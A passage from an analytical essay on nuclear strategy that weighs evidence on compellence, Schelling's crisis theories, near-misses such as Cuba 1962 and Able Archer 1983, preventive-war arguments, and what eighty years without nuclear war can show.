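Both results can be true, since having nuclear weapons might not help a state make demands of countries that lack them, while having more of them might help against a nuclear rival. But the scholars also distrusted each other's evidence. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that Kroenig's data record who came out ahead in a crisis, which may have resulted from deterrence or military force without any compellent threat. Kroenig replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that his finding survived many statistical checks and that other scholars had long accepted his source, the International Crisis Behavior data.

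Sechser and Fuhrmann's coding also drew criticism. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley asked how they had decided which state was the "challenger" in each crisis. He gave the example of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States demanded that Khrushchev remove missiles from Cuba, but Khrushchev had changed the situation by sending them there. Beardsley added that states with dangerous enemies are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so nuclear states may face harder opponents than other states do.

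A deeper problem with any comparison of success rates is that the rates don't account for how much each state demands. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand 30 percent. If both groups succeed half the time, the strong states still get three times as much.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found that nuclear compellence succeeded about 30 percent of the time, but they did not consider this rate conclusive. Governments usually avoid confrontations they expect to lose, so the crises that do happen tend to be between well-matched opponents, and nobody can predict the winner from the balance of forces. In their 2026 article, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, they make an exception for surprise threats, where a large nuclear advantage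 should help because the target had no chance to take it into account and stay out.

In the Stimson Center review, Preble and Ruiz criticise Kroenig's theory as well as his cases. They argue that once a few dozen warheads have hit a country's cities, further differences in damage mean little. They also repeat Sechser's objection that if arsenal size determines which side is more resolved, and both sides know whose arsenal is larger, the weaker side should give in at once and there should be no crisis. In the 1999 fighting at Kargil, which Kroenig counts as evidence, neither India nor Pakistan reliably knew which of them had the larger arsenal.

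Kroenig disagrees with Preble and Ruiz about whether Soviet threats worked against China in 1969. After Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards, Moscow asked foreign officials how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. In late August the head of the CIA publicly disclosed these inquiries. Two weeks later the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport and agreed to talks. Kroenig calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence. Preble and Ruiz reply that China conceded nothing of substance and that the talks dragged on inconclusively for over a decade.

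Preble and Ruiz conclude that Moscow did not make China do anything it was not already inclined to do. That goes too far, since they also say that China had resisted negotiating. The threats seem to have got China to negotiate but achieved little else, a mixed result. Preble and Ruiz also argue that every crisis is unique and can't test a general law, yet they draw one themselves, that superiority could frighten opponents but not compel them.

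### What would have counted against the theory?

Schelling was right that compellence is difficult. These counts could have shown otherwise, but in every one of them most attempts failed. The claim that compellence is harder than deterrence is plausible but much less certain, because nobody can count the attacks that deterrence prevented.

The belief that gradual bombing would change Hanoi's policy was wrong. Its defenders can say that the signals were muddled, the demand was impossible or the pain came too slowly. These explanations may be true, but they were made after the fact. If Kaplan's account is right, Schelling deserves some credit for setting a limit of a few weeks on the bombing in advance.

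The claim that the side willing to run more risk will win is untestable as people usually apply it, because they see who backed down and then conclude that the other side cared more. Testing it would require estimating, before the crisis, how much each side would lose by backing down and how much it would lose in a war. In Vietnam, the theory could have supported either forecast. The United States could do far more damage, which suggested that Hanoi would back down. But Hanoi was fighting to unify its country, while McNaughton wrote in March 1965 that 70 percent of the American aim was to avoid a humiliating defeat. An analyst who started from Hanoi's stakes would have expected it to hold out.

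"The threat that leaves something to chance" has a similar weakness, because nobody can measure the chance. A crisis that ends peacefully could have carried a 1 percent risk of war or a 30 percent risk, so an analyst can credit the outcome to skilful pressure or to luck. Records of what leaders feared can help, but the actual risk may have been larger or smaller than they thought.

Schelling had seen part of the difficulty. He wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the principles of successful play "cannot be derived by purely analytical means", a passage Field (2014) points to in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*. Schelling wanted experiments on how people actually bargain. A year later he was advising a president on what a nuclear explosion would communicate to Khrushchev, and experiments could have done little to answer that question.

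## Did crises and accidents unfold as the theory expected?

In his Berlin memo, Schelling treated the risk of an unwanted war as a bargaining tool. Three years earlier, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he had tried to work out how such a war might start. He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

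Suppose a government loses nothing if peace holds, 100 if it suffers a surprise attack, and 50 if it strikes first, because the enemy can still retaliate with its surviving weapons. If the government puts the chance of an attack at p, waiting has an expected loss of 100 × p. It should therefore strike if p is above 50 percent, even though it would much rather have peace. If more of the enemy's weapons could survive a first strike, the loss from striking first might rise to 95. The government should then wait unless it is more than 95 percent sure that an attack is coming. Forces that can survive an attack are therefore useful because they make the other side less likely to strike first out of fear.

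Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk". Ellsberg (1960) explained in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* that submarines and well-protected missiles raise the enemy's threshold without much improving one's own ability to strike first. Unprotected missiles in Europe, which Wohlstetter also opposed, would lower it, because the Soviets would have more to lose by waiting.

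Schelling wanted to know whether fear could grow by itself, with each side's suspicion adding to the other's. He found that it could not if both governments calculate correctly and know each other's position. His model gave each side a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. In one version, both sides still chose peace when that chance was 20 percent for each, but both attacked at once when it was 80 percent. Whether striking first was justified depended only on the original danger, not on each side's worries about the other's worries.

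When Schelling added warning systems to his analysis, the spiral returned. A radar crew can miss real bombers or mistake seagulls for them, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A frightened government will accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to accept more false alarms too. Schelling concluded that a country might even gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

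Schelling wrote in 1960 that "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He thought that keeping some bombers always in the air might produce more accidents but make accidental war less likely, because a commander whose bombers were already safe could wait for better information. He also warned that two countries on high alert might find it hard to stand down, since whichever relaxed first would be exposed.

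### Cuba, October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba that could hit much of the United States. An American spy plane photographed them on October 14, and eight days later Kennedy announced a naval blockade. His military chiefs urged him to bomb the sites and invade. On October 28 Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

Neither side struck first, which is what Schelling's model would predict. A Soviet first strike would have left most American bombers and submarines able to retaliate, so the Soviets would have suffered nearly as much damage as if they had waited for an American attack. But this only weakly supports the model, because anyone who thought the two leaders were simply afraid of nuclear war would have predicted the same thing.

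The dangers that came to light later are more informative. The Soviet force in Cuba had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that American officials did not know about, and American intelligence put the garrison at well under half its true size of about 42,000. According to HistoryNet, Moscow was prepared to use the short-range weapons against an invasion. On October 27 it told its commander in Cuba not to fire them without permission, but the warheads had no coded locks to stop him. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes how Americans learned of these weapons decades later from former participants, who often had documents to support their accounts.

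That same day, American ships were dropping small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Navy did not know the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). The crew had endured extreme heat and equipment breakdowns and had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. According to Orlov, whose account appears in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002), Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted two other officers and surfaced.

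One of those officers was Vasili Arkhipov, whom popular retellings credit with vetoing the launch and saving the world. Arkhipov gave a less dramatic account at a Moscow conference in 1997. He said the worst moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when an American plane blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. Savitsky might have dived at once, believing he was under attack. The National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington that gets secret records released, published the talk and thinks it implicitly confirms that Savitsky could have used the torpedo, but it is much less clear how close he came to doing so.

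An American spy plane also strayed over Siberia on October 27. The fighters sent from Alaska to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, Blanton points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, and the highest officials were mostly unaware of such dangers. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

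Theorists had foreseen several of these dangers. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling warned that governments would delegate some decisions in a crisis, and that the person on the spot might not choose as the president would. He had also urged the American and Soviet governments to find a quick way to tell each other about an accident. During the Cuban missile crisis, urgent letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the two countries set up the "hot line", a direct link between their capitals.

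The surprise-attack model treated each country as one decision-maker choosing between peace and all-out attack. But the worst dangers in Cuba involved small nuclear weapons in the hands of junior commanders, and leaders who did not know where those weapons were. The model also treated fear as a reason to strike, whereas in October 1962 fear mostly made leaders more cautious. Blanton describes Kennedy and Khrushchev stepping back because they sensed that events were getting out of control.

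They also made a deal. On the evening of October 27, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that the American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within a few months if Moscow kept the promise secret. Publicly, the United States pledged only not to invade Cuba. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, which presents Soviet defense ministry documents on the crisis, says Khrushchev saw he could not win and capitulated. "Capitulated" is too strong for a leader who got something in return, though Khrushchev seems to have decided to withdraw before he heard about the offer. For more than two decades, most people who drew lessons from Cuba did not know about the trade and thought Kennedy had won by standing firm, which made pressure look more effective than it had been.

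### Accidents in the American forces

For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched American military records for accidents and false alarms to test two theories about dangerous technology. The first is that careful organizations with plenty of backups can run it almost without serious accidents. The second is that complicated systems produce failures that nobody planned for, and that backups can make them worse. Sagan found more support for the second theory in the records, although the United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to favor the first.

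Several of Sagan's cases come from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of October 25, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Somebody had wired the alarm wrongly at a Wisconsin airfield, so it sounded the order for fighters with nuclear missiles to take off. Pilots were on their way to the runway when an officer drove out to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida. It was a false alarm, raised when a satellite came over the horizon while someone was running a test tape of such an attack.

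Another case bears on Schelling's idea about bombers in the air. The Air Force kept a B-52 circling near its warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could tell them whether the Soviets had attacked it. In January 1968 a fire broke out on the bomber, and it crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs blew up, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the plane had hit the radar, commanders would have lost the radar and their means of checking on it at once, which would have looked very much like an attack. Schelling had treated accidents and accidental war as separate problems. They often are, but at Thule an accident involving the plane meant to guard against false alarms could have caused one. The Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on routine airborne alert soon afterward.

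In each of these cases, someone noticed the mistake in time. Sagan's evidence shows that failures were common, and more common in a crisis because people were improvising, but it does not show how close any of them came to starting a war.

### Locks on the weapons

Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, worried about Americans setting off their own bombs. Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* quotes him later recalling that American nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon. He pointed out that deterrence, which works against an enemy, can't prevent an accident or dissuade a madman.

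When Iklé wrote *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), there had been no accidental nuclear explosion to study. His colleague Albert Madansky, a statistician, argued that this proved little, because the number of weapons, flights and people handling the weapons was rising quickly. Iklé and Madansky also considered who might set off a bomb without orders, and what would stop them. The memorandum proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of sensors that would keep a warhead from firing outside the conditions of a real attack.

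In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, partly because of Iklé's memorandum. Officials also wanted to be sure that an ally could not use the weapons on its own. Members of Congress who toured European bases in 1960 had seen allied planes loaded with American bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry.

Installing locks did not guarantee that people would use them properly. A forum post, *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence?*, quotes a critic who told McNamara that the locks on the Minuteman missiles had been useless for years because everyone knew the combination. McNamara, who had insisted on the locks, said he was shocked. The Air Force later denied a well-known version of the story, in which the code was eight zeros.

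Weaver reports in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that there has never been an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation. Nobody knows how many there would have been without locks and sensors. The National Security Archive quotes a nuclear weapons laboratory's admission that the risk "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known." Even so, Iklé's advice holds up better than most of what the strategists recommended. Anyone could check whether the weapons had locks, and the remedy was cheap and did not depend on guessing what Soviet leaders thought.

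### The fall of 1983

The best-known nuclear scare after Cuba, over NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, is also the most disputed. On September 1 of that year, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, thought they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. Since 1981, Soviet intelligence had been watching for preparations for a Western first strike under a project called RYaN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". In early November, NATO headquarters used Able Archer, an annual exercise, to rehearse the release of nuclear weapons.

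Many writers have claimed that Soviet leaders believed the exercise was cover for a real attack and nearly struck first. The claim began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He recalled urgent telegrams from Moscow on November 8 or 9 about an alert at American bases.

Evidence also came from sources other than him. American intelligence learned that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on alert and begun "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", according to records published by the National Security Archive (2025). Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) adds that crews loaded nuclear bombs onto several planes. General Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of increased Soviet activity but advised against raising the American alert level. He did not know how far the Soviet preparations had gone, and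 wrote in 1989 that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known.

Perroots's memo led the president's intelligence advisory board to investigate. In 1990 the board concluded that Washington might inadvertently have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Insider's *A NATO War Game Had the Soviet Union Readying for Nuclear War* (2021) reports that the board found the officers in Europe had acted correctly, but out of instinct. The State Department published the memo in an official history in 2021 and later removed it without an announcement.

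The Archive has also collected evidence from the Soviet side. Eight days after the exercise ended, Defense Minister Dmitrii Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that NATO maneuvers were becoming hard to tell from preparations for a real attack. Viktor Yesin, a missile force officer, said that his unit and others went on combat alert, and that Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, was in a protected command post at the height of the exercise. The National Security Archive (2018) concedes that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch, but argues that the fear was real and made war by miscalculation more likely.

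The historian Simon Miles makes the fullest case on the other side in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Using East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records, he argues that Warsaw Pact governments knew Able Archer was an exercise. An East German report described much of the scenario beforehand and said it did not reflect NATO's view of the actual situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave the exercise little more than a page. The Soviet alert ended on November 9, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. A government that feared the exercise was hiding a nuclear attack would have stayed on alert. The Politburo, the Party's top committee, spent its next two meetings mostly on domestic business.

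Miles also thinks that RYaN was too unfinished to have alarmed anyone. It was meant to be a computer system that weighed signs of war, such as full parking lots at government buildings and large blood drives, but its designers did not settle the list of 292 signs until 1986. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart that the main decisions about it still had to be made. The Archive cites another remark from the same conversation, that some KGB officers abroad were already sending in reports every two weeks. The KGB had therefore started collecting reports for the analytical system before the system was finished.

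The two sides also disagree about other evidence. Miles points out that many senior officials did not remember Able Archer at all. The Archive replies that they knew it as part of a larger series of maneuvers, Autumn Forge, which Marshal Akhromeev called one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. The Archive also discounts the Politburo minutes, because Andropov was ill and made important decisions from his hospital bed. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits, and that the Politburo had met without him over the Korean airliner. Both sides quote Yesin, who said that Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise but could not completely rule out an attack.

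Miles is more convincing when he argues that the Soviets did not nearly launch. Officers who spoke frankly to Hines about Soviet plans for pre-emption denied that they had expected an attack that November, and nobody has found a record of Soviet leaders discussing a first strike. But he goes too far when he calls the Soviet response "sanguine", because the Soviet air force loaded nuclear bombs onto planes, which was at least a precaution.

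Neither government seems to have been anywhere near Schelling's threshold. His warning about mutual alarm fits the episode better. If Perroots had advised an American alert, Soviet commanders would have seen real preparations instead of simulated ones, just when some of their own forces were ready to fire. That could plausibly have led to war, but he advised waiting, so we can't know whether it would have.

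A false alarm six weeks earlier is evidence for both sides. On September 26, a new Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, and the General Staff agreed at once. Miles argues that a military expecting attack would not have dismissed the warning so easily. His point about Soviet expectations in September is fair, but the system still gave a false alarm in a year when the Soviets had unusual reason to believe one.

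### Do wars begin by accident?

Historians have a more basic objection to the theory of accidental war. Gavin argues that accidents and surprise attacks driven mainly by military pressures have rarely caused modern wars. Besides misreading Pearl Harbor, the strategists relied on a popular account of July 1914, in which mobilization timetables forced Europe into a war nobody wanted. Most historians now think governments chose that war, or at least knowingly risked it. Gavin follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who thinks people studying 1914 should ask what governments should have done politically rather than how armies ran out of control. Gavin also mentions a dissenter, Andrew Szarejko, who looks for accidental wars in the American campaigns against Native Americans.

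The objection is right about the history, and it weakens the claim that the types and basing of weapons largely determine whether war breaks out. It is less useful for judging what a false alarm could do. In 1914 mobilization took days or weeks, and a mistaken report could not lead a government to destroy another country within the hour. With long-range missiles it could, so the absence of accidental wars before 1945 is little evidence about whether one could happen now. Near-misses are more direct evidence because they show which parts of the system have failed. But in each one, something also stopped the failure from spreading, and nobody can convert near-misses directly into a yearly risk of war.

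Politics helps explain why officers dismissed so many alarms. In 1962 General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, said that he had not alerted the president during one apparent warning because he suspected a signal failure, according to a news report quoted in Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War*. Petrov made a similar judgment in 1983. Both men would have found it harder to wait if their governments had already been fighting over Berlin or Cuba. In Schelling's model, a government becomes more likely to strike as it grows more convinced that an attack is coming, and a political crisis can convince it before any alarm sounds. The false alarms of October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, are therefore more worrying than most of the others.

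## Did anyone foresee eighty years without nuclear war?

Many people in the early Cold War expected a nuclear war, and some predicted when it would happen. The British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow gave the best-known deadline in 1960. He said it was certain that, unless the nuclear powers accepted limits on their weapons, other countries would build bombs too, and within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off." In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) remembered Snow predicting thermonuclear war as a "mathematical certainty" and said nobody seemed to find the forecast extravagant. Snow's actual claim was weaker, since a single accidental explosion would have fulfilled it. Mueller (1995), in *Quiet Cataclysm*, reprints Snow's words in an appendix of predictions about war and peace, which is also the source of most of the other forecasts below.

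| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand Russell | 1950 | Human extinction, a collapse into barbarism, or a world government | 2000 | Miss |
| C. P. Snow | 1960 | Bombs "going off", unless governments limit them | 1970 | Miss |
| Herman Kahn | 1961 | A "cataclysm", unless people think more seriously about strategy | 2000, perhaps 1965 | Untestable |
| Hans Morgenthau | 1979 | A "strategic nuclear war" that nothing can prevent | None, but the system could not last "for long" | Miss |
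| Jonathan Schell | 1982 | Either a final catastrophe or the abolition of nuclear weapons | "Soon" | Miss |

Snow's forecast depended partly on a failure to agree about nuclear tests, so the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere could be cited in his defence. But the treaty allowed tests underground and did not limit the number of weapons, so the race he feared went on. Kahn's warning can't be tested because nobody can say how much serious thought would have been enough. Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, thought the international system was too unstable to survive. The Cold War order did collapse twelve years later, but without the war he expected. Russell allowed for something "unforeseeable", but as UnHerd (2021) pointed out, none of his three outcomes had happened two decades after his deadline.

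These failures are not a fair sample, because Mueller picked striking predictions. Several of the forecasters also hoped to frighten governments into acting, and would have been glad to be wrong. And if Snow had been right about a large war, few people might have survived to assess his forecast.

Confident forecasts of peace have done badly too. In 1899 Jean de Bloch, a banker from Russian Poland, concluded that modern rifles had made war impossible "except at the price of suicide". Brodie and his colleagues later said something similar about hydrogen bombs. In 1913, the year before the First World War began, the American educator David Starr Jordan wrote that the great European war, "ever threatening, ever impending", would never come.

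Some people expected peace to last. Brodie thought in 1946 that retaliation could deter an attack, and Churchill said in 1955 that safety might be "the sturdy child of terror". President Truman predicted in his farewell address of January 1953 that if the West blocked Soviet expansion, the Soviet world would eventually have to change. None forecast eighty years without nuclear war, but they were right that nuclear-armed rivals could avoid a major war with each other.

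Hardly anyone seems to have foreseen that nuclear powers would also accept stalemate or defeat against opponents who had no nuclear weapons. The United States did so in Korea and Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did so in Afghanistan. Schelling admitted that few of his colleagues in the 1950s or 1960s would have expected the Soviets to fight and lose there as if nuclear weapons did not exist. He had advised Kennedy to plan for using a few nuclear weapons in the Berlin crisis.

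### The argument for attacking first

If a nuclear war with the Soviet Union was bound to come, it seemed better to fight before the Soviets had the bomb. Russell, the British philosopher, argued along these lines in the late 1940s, and so did John von Neumann, the mathematician who co-founded game theory. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The Soviet Union will soon have atomic bombs unless someone stops it.
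2. Once both sides have them, they will sooner or later fight a far worse war.
3. A war now, while only the United States has the bomb, would be short and victorious.
4. Victory would end the danger, because the winners could set up a world government with a monopoly of force.
5. Moscow will not accept such a government without at least a threat of war.

Anyone who accepts all five premises and wants as few deaths as possible has to conclude that the West should threaten war now, and fight if the threat fails. The second premise does not need to be certain. If the later war would kill 20 times as many people as a war now, any chance of it above 5 percent would justify attacking, on a simple count of expected deaths.

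Scholars still argue about how far Russell went. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, examined his statements from 1945 to 1948 and found that in public he proposed only a conditional threat of war. Until 1948 Russell thought Moscow would probably give way, but in May of that year he wrote privately that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* defends the threat as a way to prevent war and explains that Russell expected appeasement to fail with Stalin because it had failed with Hitler. Einstein, who also wanted a world government, proposed setting one up without the Soviets and leaving them free to join.

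Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, thinks an ultimatum demanding the end of Soviet sovereignty barely differs from a decision to attack. Perkins answers that Moscow would have lost only its right to arm itself and make war. But giving up that right would have been an enormous concession for Stalin, and states have usually refused much smaller demands. Russell said in 1959 that he would have been prepared to carry out the threat.

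Von Neumann was blunter. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), his obituary in *Life* magazine, quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The Soviets had tested their first bomb the year before.

The first premise was correct. In November 1945 Russell told the House of Lords that the Soviets would have the bomb within a few years, and he also predicted cheaper atomic bombs and the hydrogen bomb.

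The third premise was badly wrong. According to Lackey, the United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and no more than fifty in 1948. Nearly half its bombers failed to take off in exercises in 1947. The next year, no bomber completed its mission as planned in a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio. Even the much larger attack that General Harmon's panel studied would not have forced a surrender. Lackey concludes that an attack in 1948 would have massacred Soviet civilians and left the Red Army occupying continental Western Europe, an outcome Russell considered worse than atomic war.

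Russell did not know how few bombs there were, because the US government kept the number secret. When someone at a talk in November 1948 asked why he expected a short war, he said that people who knew had told him so.

The fourth premise depended on the third. If the Soviet Union had survived the attack, it would have kept building a bomb and would have had a much stronger motive to use it.

The second premise also looks wrong, since the two sides faced each other with nuclear weapons for four decades without a nuclear war. But this shows only that war was not certain, and the chance could still have been well above 5 percent. The claim of a quick victory is therefore the clearest failure in the argument, because officials who had the stockpile figures could have seen the mistake at the time.

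Russell and von Neumann gave too little weight to the possibility that two armed rivals might go decades without fighting. In 1959 Russell compared brinkmanship to "Chicken", a game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. He predicted that sooner or later neither side would swerve, but both did in the Cuban missile crisis three years later.

Some officials may have kept thinking about a closing window after the American monopoly ended. The American Prospect published a memo about Kennedy's July 1961 briefing on a surprise attack in late 1963. It is doubtful that the briefing described a plan for an American first strike, as the magazine claimed, because the memo does not identify the attacker and the committee that gave the briefing normally studied Soviet attacks on the United States.

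### Why has no one used a nuclear weapon since 1945?

Deterrence is the usual explanation for the absence of nuclear war. The political scientists Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1983 that a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact was almost impossible, because of both sides' military preparations and the fear of escalation to nuclear war. Soviet evidence partly supports this, since Soviet leaders did dread retaliation. But deterrence does not easily explain restraint toward opponents who could not retaliate. An American president might have worried that Moscow would avenge China or North Vietnam, but Soviet leaders had little reason to expect nuclear retaliation on behalf of Afghan guerrillas.

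Schelling attributed much of the absence of nuclear war to a taboo against using nuclear weapons. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told colleagues that they must somehow "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons." Later that year Eisenhower approved a policy that treated nuclear weapons as available for use like any other munitions. But in 1964 President Johnson said that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and that, after 19 years of restraint, using one would be a political decision of the highest order. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald later developed the fullest account of the taboo, and she emphasizes moral revulsion.

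Schelling put more weight on custom. He pointed out that people at war often settle on simple boundaries. American pilots in Korea did not bomb airfields in China, and Chinese planes from Manchuria kept to the same rule by touching down briefly in North Korea before attacking. A ban on all nuclear weapons is similarly easier to maintain than a ban on large ones. But he could not recall the danger of setting a precedent being an important consideration for Washington early in the Korean War. The taboo therefore explains later restraint better than it explains how the tradition began.

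In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Mueller argues that great-power war was already dying out. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, both superpowers were fairly content with what they had won, and Soviet ideology favored revolution over invasion. Stalin had also seen what American industry could do, since it had sent him 409,526 trucks and much else. Mueller thinks the prospect of another long conventional war would have been enough to deter Stalin.

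Memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller replies that Germany and Japan wanted to expand, while the strongest countries after 1945 were satisfied with the status quo. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 counts against his broader claim that war among developed countries was becoming obsolete. The invasion is weaker evidence against his claim about the superpowers, because Russia and NATO have not gone to war with each other.

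The remaining explanation is luck, which the false alarms and the submarine off Cuba make plausible. It is compatible with the other explanations, since deterrence could have made leaders cautious while luck kept equipment failures from starting a war.

If fear of retaliation is the main reason nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945, leaders should be much more willing to use them against countries that have no nuclear-armed friends. If the main reason is a taboo, records of private meetings should show officials rejecting useful strikes because of precedent or revulsion, and doing so more often as the tradition aged. Schelling's examples fit the taboo explanation fairly well, but officials often had several reasons at once, such as a lack of good targets or the objections of allies. In 1950, for instance, British prime minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington to urge Truman not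 to use the bomb in Korea.

Statistical tests have not settled whether nuclear weapons prevent war. In 2009 the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus reported that pairs of nuclear-armed states were far less likely to go to war with each other than other pairs of states. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller revisited the question in 2015 and calculated that his result implied a risk about 2.7 million times lower, an absurdly large effect produced by a method unsuited to very rare events. With better methods, they found no significant difference.

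In 2018, Aaron Clauset tested whether war has generally declined, using records of wars between states since 1823. He found that the calm since 1945 was not unusual enough to rule out chance, and that it would have to last at least another century to do so.

### What eighty quiet years can prove

If the risk of nuclear war is the same every year, r, the chance of getting through 80 years without one is (1 − r)^80. If someone in 1945 thought three possible values of r were equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that person should assign to each after 80 years without nuclear war. The rule multiplies each value's starting probability by (1 − r)^80, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

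| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without war | Belief in 1945 | Belief after 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 33% | 63% |
| 1% | 45% | 33% | 31% |
| 3% | 9% | 33% | 6% |

The record is strong evidence against a high yearly risk. If Snow's "certainty" meant a 95 percent chance within ten years, it implied a yearly risk of about 26 percent. At that rate, the chance of no explosion from 1960 to 2026 would be about three in a billion.

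The record is much less useful for distinguishing between low risks. Eighty years without nuclear war favor a yearly risk of 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only about two to one, and it would take about 330 such years to reach twenty to one. The difference between the two risks matters a great deal, because a yearly risk of 1 percent makes a nuclear war within the next eighty years more likely than not.

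The real risk has surely varied from year to year. A 20 percent risk of nuclear war in 1962 and 0.1 percent in every other year would still give a 74 percent chance of eighty years without one. We therefore can't tell from the absence of nuclear war whether the Cuban missile crisis was very dangerous.

The claim that deterrence works is even harder to test, because it compares the world as it is with a world without nuclear threats. Suppose deterrence has kept the yearly risk of nuclear war at 0.1 percent. If Mueller is right, the risk might have been 0.1 percent anyway. Eighty years without nuclear war would then have the same 92 percent chance under both theories, so we can't use the record to choose between them. Even a nuclear war would not refute the claim that deterrence makes war less likely, since an unlikely event can still happen.

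Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is right that nobody really knows why there has been no thermonuclear war. Historians have read millions of pages on the First World War without agreeing on what caused it, and explaining why a war never happened is even harder. Strategists correctly predicted that fear of retaliation would weigh on Soviet leaders, but we can't test whether that fear prevented a war they would otherwise have fought.

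The record of eighty years without nuclear war is less reassuring once we account for the fact that only living people can look back on it. London Review of Books' *Command and Control* mentions that people sometimes offer the world's survival as solid proof that deterrence works. One way to correct for this selection effect is to imagine many possible histories and pick a person at random from everyone alive in any of them. If a full-scale war would have left a tenth as many people, the final beliefs in the table become about 42, 38 and 21 percent.

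Some philosophers reject this correction, arguing that a man who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the riflemen meant to miss. In any case, the correction matters much less for small-scale nuclear use. If the United States had dropped one bomb on a Chinese airfield in 1951, nearly everyone would have survived to know about it.

### Forecasts to 2045

Later forecasters have mostly given probabilities instead of certainties. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, 79 specialists estimated the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their median estimate was 20 percent. No attack occurred, but that was the more likely outcome even by their estimate, so it is only weak evidence that they were too pessimistic.

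*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert put the chance at 5 percent, the median superforecaster at 1 percent, and a sample of the American public at 10 percent. Spread evenly over twenty years, these are yearly risks of about 0.26, 0.05 and 0.5 percent. The beliefs in the table imply about a 10 percent chance of some nuclear war over a similar period, though that figure depends heavily on the three rates chosen at the start.

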